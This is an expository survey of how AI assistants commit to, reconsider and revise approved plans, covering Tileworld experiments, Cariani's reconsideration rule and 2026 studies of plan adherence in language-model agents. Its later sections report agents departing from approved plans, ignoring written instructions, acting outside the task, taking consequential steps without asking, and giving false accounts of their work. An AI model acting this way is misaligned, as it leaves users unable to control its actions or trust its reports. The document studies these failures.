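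If the assistant never checked the travel budget, it may buy the direct tickets without anyone foreseeing the effect on the Turin trip. In that case, nobody intentionally cancelled the trip or accepted its cancellation as a side effect. The sales team can still complain that the assistant should have checked the budget, or that the user should have told it that other teams were relying on the same money.

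## When may an approved plan be reopened, and what survives the change?

Suppose the assistant discovers in January, before buying the Lyon tickets, that buying them would prevent the sales team's trip to Turin. The plan the user approved in December can still go ahead. Should the assistant treat the train journey as settled or reopen it?

Cariani separates the question of when an agent should reopen something it has settled (reconsideration) from the question of how it should repair the rest of its plan if it then reaches a different answer (revision). Most work on reconsideration concerns an agent that made its own plan, so this section starts with that case and then brings in the approver.

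### Bold and cautious agents

Researchers call an agent "bold" if it never reconsiders its plans and "cautious" if it reconsiders them all the time. A bold agent may keep working towards something that is no longer worth having, while a cautious one may get nothing done. Cariani prefers "stubborn" to "bold", since changing a plan can take boldness.

In 1990 Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced Tileworld, a simulated grid in which researchers can measure this trade-off. An agent earns points by pushing tiles into holes and must get around obstacles. New holes appear and old ones vanish while it works. Pollack and Ringuette meant the grid as an abstract picture of a robot delivering messages around an office.

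Their agent followed the 1988 design of Bratman and colleagues. It chose a hole, formed the intention to fill it, and ignored other holes unless one triggered the filter override. A new hole triggered the override if its score exceeded the current hole's by more than a threshold, v. With v set at 10, an agent on its way to a 20-point hole would ignore a 28-point hole but stop to consider a 35-point one. If the threshold is low enough, every new hole triggers the override and the agent is fully cautious.

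Once the agent was deliberating, it could simply pick the hole with the highest score, or it could use a more careful estimate:

LV(h) = score(h) / ( dist(a, h) + Σ 2 × dist(h, tᵢ) )

Here LV is the "likely value" of hole h, a is the agent, and the tᵢ are the tiles needed to fill the hole. The estimate divides the hole's score by the agent's distance from the hole plus twice the distance from the hole to each tile. Suppose the new 35-point hole is 10 steps from the agent and needs one tile that lies 10 steps from the hole. Its likely value is 35/30, or about 1.2. If the 20-point hole is 2 steps from the agent and its one tile lies 4 steps from the hole, its likely value is 20/10, or 2. The new hole triggers reconsideration, but the agent keeps its original plan because the 20-point hole has the higher likely value.

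In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simpler Tileworld and replaced the override with a set rule for when to deliberate. Their cautious agent deliberated at every tick, their bold agent deliberated only after finishing what it was doing, and an intermediate agent deliberated after a fixed number of ticks. According to Cariani, bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time on deliberation, and cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

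Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* describes a larger experiment with the override restored. The original game gave agents little to deliberate about, so Pollack's team added fuel to manage, stockpiles to build, and extra points for tiles of the right shape. They compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of 80,000 ticks for each combination. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan, while the least committed always stopped to weigh any change it noticed.

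More committed agents tended to score higher. The gap between the most and least committed was modest but statistically significant at all but the slowest and fastest of the 11 rates of change. Beyond a certain point, more commitment made no difference.

Pollack explains the pattern by two opposing effects. In a slow world, few new options appear and the agent has time to consider them, so it gains little by ignoring them. As the world speeds up, the agent loses more by deliberating, and commitment becomes more useful. But in a very fast world, the agent completes only a few of its possible tasks, so each good opportunity it ignores is a bigger loss.

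The two experiments gave somewhat different results in worlds that change very fast. Kinny and Georgeff's cautious agents did better there, whereas Pollack's committed agents lost their advantage but did not fall behind. Both the agents and the environments differed between the experiments, so it is hard to know which difference matters. Neither result transfers directly to the Lyon case, because a Tileworld agent that changes course loses only its own time, while an assistant that moves a meeting also takes up the time of 20 other people.

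### Habits of not reconsidering

Bratman sorts new information by how strongly it calls for reconsidering a plan. Some information requires a person to reconsider, as when they come to believe they can't do what they intended. Other information, such as a further reason for going ahead, gives them no reason to reconsider. What he calls "prima facie triggers" fall in between. They weaken the case for the plan or add an attractive alternative, as when someone on the way to the theatre learns that a string quartet is playing nearby.

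Even when reconsidering a plan would change the user's mind, it is worthwhile only if the improvement outweighs the effort of reconsidering. Suppose moving the team meeting to Lille would be an improvement worth 300 euros, but comparing the two cities and tracing the effects on everyone's other plans would take 500 euros' worth of time. The user does better not to reconsider, even though doing so would lead them to prefer Lille.

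People usually decide by habit whether to reconsider a plan, and Bratman judges these habits by their long-run effects, including how much they help others rely on the person. If a habit is reasonable by this standard, so is keeping a plan out of that habit, even when reconsidering would have led to a better result.

This invites the objection that rule-utilitarians face. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart called it "superstitious rule-worship" to keep to a useful rule when breaking it would clearly do more good. Bratman responds by limiting the habits to cases where it isn't obvious to the person that reopening a plan would be worth the trouble. When it is obvious, they are obliged to reopen the plan, unless they have a special reason to distrust their own judgement.

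The exception for distrust is minor for a person planning alone, but it matters more when an assistant works from a plan that somebody else approved.

### Cariani's rule

People already have habits of reconsidering their plans, but a programmer has to give an artificial agent a rule for doing so. Cariani wants a rule that is precise enough to program, applies to any task, and takes almost no computation to run. He criticizes four existing approaches.

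Pollack and Ringuette's comparison of scores takes little compute, but it is tied to one version of one game. Suppose an agent's goal is to reach 100 points as soon as possible, and it already has 95. It is on its way to a distant 20-point hole when a 5-point hole opens beside it. Filling the nearby hole would bring the agent to 100 sooner, but that hole never triggers the override because its score is lower.

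Kinny and Georgeff's rule of reconsidering a plan at fixed intervals works for any task, but it doesn't depend on what has happened. The agent may therefore deliberate when nothing has changed, or continue with its plan despite an important change. Cariani thinks a policy of reconsidering when something relevant changes will do strictly better.

A designer could instead compare how desirable the two options are overall, and reopen the plan if the new one is better by a large enough margin. Cariani notes a small difficulty with this. The size of the margin means nothing until the designer has fixed a scale, just as "ten degrees warmer" means nothing without a choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. His main objection is that an agent deliberates by working out how desirable each option is overall, so doing this to decide whether to deliberate would save no work.

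The last approach, metareasoning, treats the choice to deliberate as a decision in its own right. In one Tileworld model, by Schut and colleagues, the agent estimates how many holes have appeared since it last deliberated, then divides its average distance from all squares on the board by that number. It sticks to its plan if the result is larger than its distance from the hole it intends to fill. If the average distance is 8 and the agent is 3 steps from its hole, it carries on after two new holes (8/2 = 4) but deliberates after four (8/4 = 2).

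Cariani doubts that these are good estimates of anything, since they leave out how valuable or close the new holes are. He also doubts that the comparison should be called reasoning about reasoning, because the agent is running a simple test on its surroundings and the label adds little.

His own rule keeps the simple test and makes it general. The desirability of an option depends on various factors, which he calls determinants, and an agent knows some of them at little or no cost. It should reopen a settled question if an alternative is much better on at least one of these known determinants:

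dᵢ(alternative) − dᵢ(current) > τᵢ

Here dᵢ is the value of an option on determinant i, and τᵢ is the threshold for that determinant. Suppose the assistant tracks cost, with a threshold of 1,000 euros, and average journey time, with a threshold of one hour. Moving from Lyon to a hall in Lille would save 600 euros and 90 minutes. The saving in money is below its threshold, but the saving in time is above its threshold and triggers reconsideration. The assistant then evaluates Lille fully, and may still choose Lyon if it finds that the Lille hall has fixed seats.

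Under the rule, the assistant compares an option only with the plan's existing answer to the same question. Lille competes with Lyon because both answer "Which city?". If the plan doesn't yet name a caterer, a cheap caterer has no competitor in the plan, and the assistant will consider it as usual when it fills that gap. The rule therefore applies only to possible revisions, not to refinements.

One weakness of the rule is that a single good feature is enough to trigger deliberation. A free hall in Reykjavik would pass the test on venue cost, and the assistant would have to deliberate to reject it. Cariani doesn't explain how to set the thresholds, and he calls for simulations that compare his rule with its rivals. The choice of determinants matters just as much. If the assistant tracks only cost and journey time, the discovery about Turin won't trigger deliberation, because neither has changed.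 A designer who wants an assistant to notice harm to other people has to include that harm among the determinants.

### Commitment as a setting in language-model planners

*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses "commitment" in a different sense, to mean how much a planner relies on facts it hasn't observed. An aggressive planner guesses what it doesn't know, plans all the way to the goal, and replans only when an action fails. A conservative planner plans as far as its observations allow and extends the plan after each successful stretch.

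They tested both strategies on 100 problems in which a model had to fetch a coin from one of nine rooms. The model was given the coin's location but not how the rooms were connected. In some runs, aggressive planners also received statistics about the set of problems, for example that room 2 lies directly east of room 1 in 86 per cent of them. A hybrid planner started aggressive and turned conservative after a certain number of failures. The model got the coin in nearly every run, so the strategies differed mainly in how many failed attempts and model calls they needed. The table gives the average of each per problem, in that order.

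| Planner | DeepSeek-Flash | Gemini-3-Flash | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.03 / 4.23 | 0.09 / 4.43 | 0.00 / 4.45 |
| Aggressive, no statistics | 3.10 / 4.09 | 2.69 / 3.68 | 2.61 / 3.61 |
| Aggressive, with statistics | 1.47 / 2.47 | 1.51 / 2.51 | 1.62 / 2.62 |
| Hybrid, with statistics | 1.01 / 2.71 | 1.09 / 2.90 | 1.06 / 2.99 |

Without statistics, guessing saved less than one call per problem and added about three failures. With statistics, it cut calls by around 40 per cent, although the planners still failed about one and a half times per problem. Conservative planners never received the statistics, so the second comparison doesn't separate the benefit of having good information from the benefit of using it to guess.

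Huang and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a simulated household, where models could use common sense about where people keep things. DeepSeek-Flash averaged 2.83 failures and 3.81 calls per problem when it planned aggressively, and 1.33 failures and 5.69 calls when it planned conservatively. The trade-off disappeared when the model wrote a formal description of the problem for a separate planning program to solve. The conservative version then failed slightly more often than the aggressive one and needed about twice as many calls.

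The models also treated the statistics almost as facts. When writing formal descriptions, Gemini-3-Flash sometimes put back a likely connection between rooms after observing that it wasn't there. The statistics were accurate, because the researchers had computed them from the test problems. Inaccurate statistics would presumably do more damage, but nobody tested this.

These experiments can help decide how much a plan should settle before anyone approves it. An aggressive planner might present the user with a particular hall and train that it had only guessed were available. Each wrong guess would then mean revising something the user had approved. A conservative planner would leave those choices open and fill them in later without changing the approved plan. The experiments don't measure stability in Bratman's sense, because the goal stays the same throughout and no better goal appears.

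Huang and colleagues recommend aggressive planning where the planner has reliable background knowledge and mistakes are easy to undo, as when an agent clicks the wrong link on a familiar website, and conservative planning where mistakes are serious or irreversible. They note that this advice is based on two artificial environments, but it fits the Lyon case well. A wrong move in a maze requires one more call to the model, while a wrong booking may cost a deposit.

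### Keep, patch or discard

If the user changes their mind halfway through the work, starting again would waste results that are still good, but carrying on regardless would produce something the user no longer wants. In *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision*, Chowdhury (2026) studies a middle course, which Chowdhury calls "salvage", where the agent decides whether to keep each existing result, patch it with little effort, or discard it.

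The method treats a plan as a graph. Each node contains a sub-goal, the result the agent obtained for it, and the resources used to obtain that result. Links show which results the agent used to produce others. The agent also records which user requirements it relied on at each node.

Chowdhury's main example is a search for a hotel. The agent has found a list of hotels, filtered it by location, and filtered the remainder by rating. It was about to rank what was left when the user spoke up. What the agent should do depends on the kind of change:

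- "Also check the reviews" adds a requirement. All three results are still good, and the agent adds a step at the end.
- "Never mind the fancy options" withdraws a requirement. The agent drops the rating filter and patches the ranking step so that it covers the longer list.
- "I'd rather be near the airport" replaces a requirement. The location filter is out of date, and so is everything the agent built on it, including the rating filter.

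The last case is the one agents get wrong. If a language model considers only the rating filter, it will treat the filtered list as still valid because the user hasn't said anything about ratings. But the list contains only hotels in the old location.

Chowdhury proves that this problem doesn't depend on how capable the model is. Suppose a judge sees only the requirement that governs a step and whether the user has changed that requirement. The requirement for the rating filter is unchanged in two cases. In the first, the list of hotels that went into the filter is still good, so the agent should keep the filter's result. In the second, the list is out of date, so the agent should discard the result. The judge sees the same information in both cases, so it must give the same answer. If that answer is "keep", the agent reuses a bad result in the second case, and if it is "patch" or "discard",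 the agent does unnecessary work in the first. So no fixed rule for judging steps in isolation can always be safe while also keeping work to a minimum.

Models judging one step at a time still made mistakes even when told whether each step's inputs were still good, which in principle should have removed the difficulty. Chowdhury instead has the model answer one question, about what kind of change the user has made, and lets ordinary code trace the consequences through the graph. The result is both safe and as efficient as possible if the model answers correctly, the agent's records of what depends on what are complete, and a reliable program plans the remaining steps. The proof adapts rules from the theory of belief revision, which describes how to give up some beliefs when new information arrives without losing more than necessary.

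A test on 188 artificial plans compared three ways of using GPT-4o to decide which results to reuse after a change. When it judged each step alone, it recovered 28 per cent of the possible savings and reused 30 out-of-date results. When it also knew the state of each step's inputs, it recovered 52 per cent and reused two out-of-date results. When it only classified the change and left the rest to code, it recovered all the savings and reused no out-of-date ones. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash also got everything right with the last method.

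Chowdhury also drew on 1,080 cases from a travel-planning benchmark. Starting again used an average of 119.15 of the benchmark's own units. Keeping, patching and discarding with correct labels used 67.95, or 43 per cent less, and always led to a correct answer. Keeping everything gave a wrong answer in a third of the cases, and ignoring the change gave a wrong answer in all of them. The 43 per cent saving assumes that the agent has understood the change. When GPT-4o had to interpret the change from loosely worded requests, it achieved about 90 per cent of that saving. All its mistakes came from one phrase, "that's more than I need", which it took as a change of preference when the user only wanted less of the same.

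A smaller test, of 120 runs with GPT-5, is relevant to how agents should remember a plan. The agent passed 11 per cent of the time when it started again after the change. It did no better when it kept its work and the whole conversation, including many instructions that no longer applied. It passed 52 per cent of the time when it kept its work but replaced the conversation with a note of what was done and what remained.

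The models in these experiments are now old, and newer ones may reason better about single steps, but the theorem will apply to them too. Chowdhury wrote or paraphrased the changes instead of collecting them from real users. The method assumes that no step is under way when the change arrives, that the agent has recorded every dependency, and that discarding a result undoes it.

The last assumption often fails outside a benchmark. Suppose the user says "Make it Lille instead". The assistant can keep the list of participants and their dietary needs, change the city in the invitation, and discard its comparison of halls in Lyon. If it has already signed a contract for one of those halls, it can delete the result from its records but will still owe the money. The assistant also has to record why it made each choice. It can keep the dates of 8 and 9 March if it picked them to avoid the user's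 board meeting, but has to reconsider them if it picked them because the hall in Lyon was free.

### Who may reopen an approved plan?

When an assistant finds a reason to change a plan that the user has approved, we have to ask whether the change is legitimate. That question doesn't arise in Chowdhury's examples, where the user changes the request, or in Tileworld, where the agent changes its own plans.

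A solitary planner who reconsiders and finds a better option can adopt it. When a plan needs approval, reconsidering and adopting are separate steps. The stability norm doesn't stop the assistant from comparing Lyon with Lille as often as it likes, provided this doesn't delay the work. But if the assistant finds that Lille is better, it can only propose the change, as with the venue in Geneva.

The assistant therefore needs one policy for when to deliberate and another for when to raise the matter with the user. Raising it takes up the user's attention, and asking "Would you consider Lille?" invites them to reopen a choice that they and 20 other people have been treating as settled. An assistant might sensibly look into any alternative that saves 200 euros but mention only those that save 1,000. The user is best placed to set the higher figure, because they bear most of the burden of an interruption.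 Some worthwhile changes will go unmentioned as a result, just as Bratman's planners miss some worthwhile changes because their habits are stable.

Under Bratman's rule about obvious cases, someone planning alone should reconsider when they see that a change is clearly worth making. This rule also works differently for the assistant, which always has a reason to distrust its own judgement that Lille is better, because the user may know things it doesn't. When a better option is obvious to the assistant, it should tell the user, even if the user would normally prefer not to hear about alternatives.

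If the plan becomes impossible, for example because every suitable hall in Lyon costs more than 6,000 euros, the assistant has to reopen it, but the user still chooses the remedy. While it waits for an answer, the assistant can place a free hold on a 6,300-euro hall, as long as the user can let the hold lapse at no cost. It should also leave alone the parts of the plan that the problem doesn't affect, such as the decision about trains.

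The Turin trip falls between these cases. The Lyon plan is still possible and, by the measures the user approved, no worse than before. But the user never considered the loss of the sales team's trip, so the assistant should ask before it buys the tickets. If the cheap fares end on Friday, it should also tell the user that fares will be higher after that.

Even when the assistant is free to change its own choices, such as the caterer, it has some reason to keep them, because other people may have begun to rely on them. If it switches caterers, a participant with a severe allergy who has already checked the menu with the first one would have to check again with the second.

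### When the approver changes their mind

The norm of stability also applies to the user. A user who moves the meeting from Lyon to Lille and back on a whim is open to the same criticism as the traveller who bought tickets to both Boston and Chicago. But the norm concerns how firmly people should keep to their own plans. It doesn't settle who may change a plan that two parties are working from, so it gives the assistant no right to hold the user to the plan. In the Lyon case, the user has the authority to change it. The assistant can point out that the deposit is non-refundable and that 20 people have arranged their week around Lyon, and it should then do as the user decides.

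The assistant has to be sure that the user has decided to change the plan. "Lisbon would have been nice" may only express a passing regret. "I'm wondering about Lisbon" suggests that the user is reconsidering, which may not lead to a change. On Cariani's account, reconsidering something means undoing one's commitment to it for the time being. While the user reconsiders, the assistant should put off anything that would be expensive to reverse, such as signing for the hall, and carry on with work that will be useful either way, such as collecting dietary needs.

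Chowdhury's method interprets the user's request once and applies that interpretation to the whole plan, so a single misreading can affect every step that follows. In the travel benchmark, GPT-4o's mistakes led it to discard results that were still good. Chowdhury counts this as erring in the safe direction, which is true for a list of search hits, but discarding 20 train tickets by mistake means paying for them twice. Before cancelling anything, the assistant should tell the user how it has understood the change and wait for confirmation.

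After a change, the assistant also has to work out which of the user's earlier approvals still hold. Suppose the user has definitely replaced Lyon with Lille and said nothing about the other lines of the plan. By the logic of the graph, a line that didn't depend on Lyon keeps its approval. The total budget of 10,000 euros probably survives, since it reflects what the company can spend. The limit of 6,000 euros for the hall is less certain, because the user may have accepted it as a fair price for Lyon and expect to pay less in Lille. The assistant often can't tell which lines depended on the city, because a click on "approve" covers them all and records no reasons. It can send the user the full revised plan, including the old limits, and ask whether they still apply.

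## Do language-model agents carry out the plans they state?

A user who has approved the Lyon plan relies on the assistant to carry it out. In 2026 several research groups measured plan adherence in language-model agents, which is how closely an agent's actions match the steps of a plan it stated or was given. Much of the evidence comes from coding agents, whose work leaves a detailed record.

### An assigned plan for fixing bugs

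*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examines 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model fix bugs in real software projects. SWE-agent's standard instructions include a four-phase plan, but nothing forces the model to follow it. The phases are finding and reading the relevant code (navigation), writing a test that shows the bug (reproduction), changing the code (patching) and testing the change (validation).

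The researchers labelled each action with the phase it belonged to and gave each run three scores between 0 and 1:

- Phase compliance (PPC) is the share of the plan's phases that the agent carried out at least once.
- Order compliance (POC) looks at when the agent first entered each phase. It is the largest number of phases that came in the planned order, divided by the number of phases in the plan.
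- Phase fidelity (PPF) is the number of phases in the plan, divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run taken together. It falls below 1 when the agent does a kind of work that the plan doesn't include.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the three:

PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3)

In one run, the plan was to navigate the code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch, but the agent tried to reproduce the bug before it had looked at the code. It carried out all four phases and added no others, so its phase compliance and fidelity were both 1. Only navigation was out of order, so its order compliance was 3/4. Its overall score was the geometric mean of the three, (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.91.

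Another run went straight from navigation to patching and stopped there. It scored 0.5 for phases, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, which gives 0.63 overall. The formula counts a missing phase twice, because the omission lowers both the phase and order scores. An agent that completed the four phases in order and also ran the project's existing tests would have a fidelity of 4/5 and an overall score of 0.93. Liu and colleagues regard running those tests as useful, but the agent would still lose points for it.

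The study tested four models: OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, and Devstral-small, a coding model from Mistral AI. The main experiments used 497 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection. Devstral-small usually went through the phases in order but often added other kinds of work. DeepSeek-V3 added almost nothing, with a fidelity of 0.99, but frequently left phases out or changed their order. DeepSeek-R1 complied least with the plan. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction on easier bugs, whose reports were likely to show where the fault was, and followed the plan more closely on harder ones.

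Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 complied with the plan significantly more on the bugs they fixed than on those they didn't. DeepSeek-V3 showed no significant difference. GPT-5 mini complied slightly more on the bugs it failed to fix, though this could be chance. Its behaviour makes such comparisons hard to interpret, because an agent that turns to the plan mainly when a bug is difficult will tend to comply more in the runs that fail, even if the plan helps.

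### No plan, poor plans and reminders

Liu and colleagues also ran the agents with no plan and with six variations of the standard plan to see what the plan contributed. All four models fixed fewer bugs without a plan. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which still did much of what was in the plan. It was larger for the two DeepSeek models, which mostly read some code and then patched it. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest drop, although it had followed the plan least closely, so a plan can help an agent that only partly follows it.

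Devstral-small's high compliance is weak evidence that the plan guided its behavior, because it behaved in much the same way with no plan. The altered plans are a better test. When the plan put patching before reproduction, Devstral-small still tended to reproduce the bug first. When the plan left reproduction out, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often did it anyway, but less consistently than with no plan. The altered plans had some influence on the models, but less than their training did.

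Liu and colleagues conclude that a bad plan is worse than none, because leaving out one phase could hurt performance more than removing the whole plan. GPT-5 mini did much worse when the plan omitted validation, because it had relied on testing to catch and correct faulty patches. DeepSeek-V3 tended to skip validation anyway, and its performance dropped little. DeepSeek-R1's results are hard to interpret because, when the plan omitted reproduction, the model wrote malformed commands in 349 cases and the runs broke down, which may have little to do with the quality of the plan.

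Adding sensible steps could also make an agent perform worse. One variation added an instruction to run the project's existing tests at the beginning and the end. DeepSeek-V3 fixed fewer bugs with this instruction, probably because the long test output distracted it from the bug. Asking for a summary at the end made little difference to any model except DeepSeek-R1.

Each model also fixed some bugs only when it had no plan, from 11 for DeepSeek-R1 to 34 for GPT-5 mini. Much of this was luck, and the numbers fell to between 4 and 16 once the researchers excluded bugs with inconsistent results across repeated runs. In the cases they inspected, the model following the plan wrote a faulty test to reproduce the bug, then kept changing its patch to pass that test. A person in this position would have good reason to reconsider that step of the plan.

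In the simplest and most useful variation, the researchers put the standard plan back into the model's context every five steps. This helped all four models fix more bugs. Compliance rose for DeepSeek-V3 but stayed about the same for the others, so the reminders must have helped in some way that the compliance score doesn't capture. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reminders stopped agents from drifting into side issues, such as exploring unrelated folders.

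The researchers repeated the work on SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection that the models are less likely to have seen in training. Compliance was 13 per cent lower on average, but this comparison covers only the 31 bugs that at least one model could fix.

### Plans that agents write themselves

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that, like the Lyon assistant, draft their own plans. The agents used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. Their tasks came from four collections: 134 household chores in a simulation called ALFWorld, 1,341 website tasks from Mind2Web, 204 more from WebArena, and 500 bugs from SWE-bench Verified.

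The agent first wrote a plan for the task, choosing among a fixed list of steps, a list to update after each step, a hierarchy of subgoals, and several alternative plans to try. The researchers then gave the plan to an ordinary agent that chose one action at a time and could ignore the plan.

A rule-based program compared the plan with what the agent did. It ignored any step that didn't correspond to an observable action, and counted the plan as preserved only if it could match every remaining step to the agent's actions in the stated order. Extra actions in between were allowed. The table shows the percentage of runs that preserved the plan, averaged over three repetitions.

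| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Mind2Web | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| WebArena | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 |

Oota and colleagues give a range of 22 to 45 per cent for the first three rows, which leaves out Gemma's lower result on SWE-bench.

Agents were much less likely to preserve longer plans. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4-Flash preserved 73 per cent of its shortest plans, 39 per cent of those with four or five steps, 10 per cent of those with eight to ten, and 6 per cent of those with more than ten. On ALFWorld, all the models preserved hardly any plans of eight or more steps.

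A measure that counts a plan as preserved only if the agent carries out every step tends to give lower scores for longer plans. Suppose an agent has an 80 per cent chance of carrying out each step, regardless of what happened at the others. It will preserve about half of its three-step plans, a third of its five-step plans and a tenth of its ten-step plans. An approver should therefore expect some departure from almost any long plan that isn't enforced, although the decline doesn't show that agents lose track of long plans as they go along.

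Hierarchical plans also did badly. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Flash preserved 11 per cent of them, compared with 31 per cent of the step-by-step plans. But its hierarchical plans averaged nine or ten steps and its step-by-step plans about five, so length may explain much of the difference.

To check the matching program, two people independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs. They agreed on 71, which gives a score of 0.35 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The program scored 0.31 with one person and 0.34 with the other. It agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with each other, but people often disagree about whether an agent has followed a plan.

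In one published example, an agent planned to find a pillow, put it on the sofa, then find a second pillow and put that on the sofa too. It found both pillows on the same armchair, so it never had to search for the second. Raters might disagree about whether it skipped the step of finding the second pillow or had already completed it.

### When software enforces the plan

Oota and colleagues also built four programs, one for each kind of plan, that directed the agent's work according to the plan. For a hierarchical plan, for example, the program handed out the subgoals one after another and combined the results. They measured whether the agents completed more tasks with these programs. They didn't measure whether the runs kept to the planned order, because the program determined the order.

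The table gives success rates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash in per cent. For the last column, the researchers ignored the agent's choice and used the kind of plan that worked best across the whole collection.

| Tasks | No plan | Plan, not enforced | Agent's own kind of plan, enforced | Best single kind, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0 | 48.0 | 72.1 | 91.8 |
| Mind2Web | 5.8 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
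| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4 | 36.0 | 41.5 | 44.2 |
| WebArena | 45.5 | 47.2 | 46.0 | 58.0 |

An unenforced plan made little difference to this model. Across the three models and four collections, enforcing the kind of plan the agent chose worked better than leaving it unenforced in 10 of the 12 combinations, and the difference was small in the other two. The largest gains in the last column also depended on someone other than the model choosing the kind of plan. The models' own choices suited individual tasks no better than random choices in the same proportions would have.

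The 91.8 per cent on ALFWorld comes from making the agent write several alternative plans for every task. The program tried each plan, resetting the simulation in between, and a judge picked the best attempt. The extra attempts, about three per task, explain only part of the gain. With three attempts and the same kind of judge but no plan, the agent succeeded on 52.6 per cent of tasks. The method has limited use outside a simulation, where attempts often can't be undone. An assistant can compare three halls on paper, but it can't rent one, see how the meeting goes, and then undo the rental and the meeting before trying the next.

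Enforcement didn't ensure that agents finished their plans, because each run was limited to 24 actions. In one set of runs on SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's hierarchical plans averaged almost 14 steps. The model completed about two steps on average, and finished the whole plan in 0.5 per cent of tasks. Yet it fixed more bugs with hierarchical plans than with any other kind. Many of the planned steps evidently weren't necessary, so an agent can do what its user wanted without completing most of its plan.

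The four programs make the agent follow its plan more closely, but they also divide up the work and call the model differently from the ordinary agent. Their higher success rates therefore show that the systems work better as a whole, but not how much of the benefit comes from following the plan. The programs also enforce only the order of the steps, not their details. For example, a program that makes the assistant rent a hall before it buys tickets won't stop it from renting one in Lisbon when the plan names another city.

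### Asking a language model to judge

Researchers can ask a language model to read the plan and the record of the run instead of matching steps by rule. Jia and colleagues proposed a framework for this in 2025, called Goal-Plan-Action (GPA), which assesses separately whether the plan suits the goal and whether the actions fit the plan. Liu and colleagues object that such judges are expensive and may give unstable scores.

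Oota and colleagues used a judge of this kind alongside their matching program. The judge rated each plan's quality from 0 to 3, seeing only the goal, the available tools and the plan. These ratings hardly predicted success. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's plans scored 2.84 on average when nothing enforced them, but the agent completed fewer than half of the tasks. The correlation between quality and success on individual tasks was never stronger than 0.18.

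For adherence, the judge had to find evidence in the record that the agent had completed each step. It was to ignore extra actions unless they replaced a planned step or prevented its completion. If the agent had openly revised the plan, the judge was to compare the later actions with the revised version. The rule about revisions is reasonable when the agent works from its own plan. But if a user has approved the plan, an assistant could announce a different one halfway through, carry that out perfectly and still receive full marks.

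The agents that updated their list after each step completed 100 per cent of their planned steps on ALFWorld with every model. They had a related advantage, because an agent allowed to rewrite the rest of its plan at any time can easily end up with a plan that matches what it did.

### Written instructions in real projects

Experiments with set tasks don't show how agents behave in ordinary use. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) examines files of standing instructions that software developers write for coding agents, such as how to name things or where to put tests. An agent reads the file at the start of each session. The instructions aren't a plan, but like the 6,000-euro limit in the Lyon plan, they are constraints the agent should respect whatever else it decides.

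The researchers collected 621 versions of such instruction files and 6,541 sets of changes that GitHub Copilot, Claude Code or OpenAI Codex made while those files were in force. They kept only explicit instructions that required a definite action and whose effects would be visible in the finished files. "Run the linter", for instance, didn't qualify, because the finished files don't show whether the agent ran this checking tool. A language model then wrote a small program to test compliance with each instruction. The researchers could check 2,053 instructions against at least one relevant change.

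The average compliance rate was 59.8 per cent, but agents followed 54.4 per cent of the instructions every time and 37.3 per cent never. They followed the remaining 8.3 per cent some of the time. This split is partly because about a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant change, so their rate had to be either 0 or 100 per cent. Even among instructions with at least five relevant changes, 86 per cent were at one extreme or the other.

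In practice, some terms of a plan seem to hold reliably and others seem to have no effect, and someone who approves plans can find out which by checking the first few results. This split matters more to the approver than the average, because any given term would hold about 60 per cent of the time only if agents ignored instructions at random. Copilot complied 66 per cent of the time and Claude Code 52 per cent, and agents followed instructions about how to write the code more often than instructions about testing.

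The measurements contain a good deal of error. One of the researchers inspected 94 of the checking programs and found that only 71.3 per cent tested the instruction faithfully. A common fault was to treat an example in the instruction as a requirement, which makes compliance look too low. Many programs also reported compliance when they found nothing relevant to check. The researchers tried to filter out such cases, but any that remained would make compliance look too high.

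### What users report

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) started from users' complaints, whereas the studies above didn't ask users whether they minded what the agent did. The researchers gathered 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a language model to find 6,623 reports of what they call delegation failures, where an agent carries out a task in a way its user didn't expect. They then sorted these reports into 23 categories in seven groups.

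The category closest to a broken plan is "execution deviation", with 763 reports, or 11.5 per cent. Only agents that ran on without making progress (15.4 per cent) and agents that ignored an explicit instruction (13.0 per cent) were reported more often. The researchers paraphrase one user's complaint as "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else." The category also covers departures from any other procedure the user expected, including plans the user had accepted only tacitly.

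Several other categories also concern approved plans:

- In 7.5 per cent of the reports, the agent did work outside the task.
- In 4.2 per cent, it took a consequential step without asking.
- In 10.3 per cent, it gave a false account of what it had done, which makes every other departure harder to discover.
- In 0.5 per cent, it kept to a plan after events had made the plan unsuitable. A high adherence score would hide this failure.

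These are shares of reported failures, so they don't show how often agents break plans. People post about what annoys or alarms them, and the language model that sorted the posts missed about a third of the failures in a test sample. The group that includes execution deviation and ignored instructions fell from 31 to 21 per cent of reports over the 18 months. Agents may have begun to follow plans and instructions more closely, or users may have posted more about other problems.

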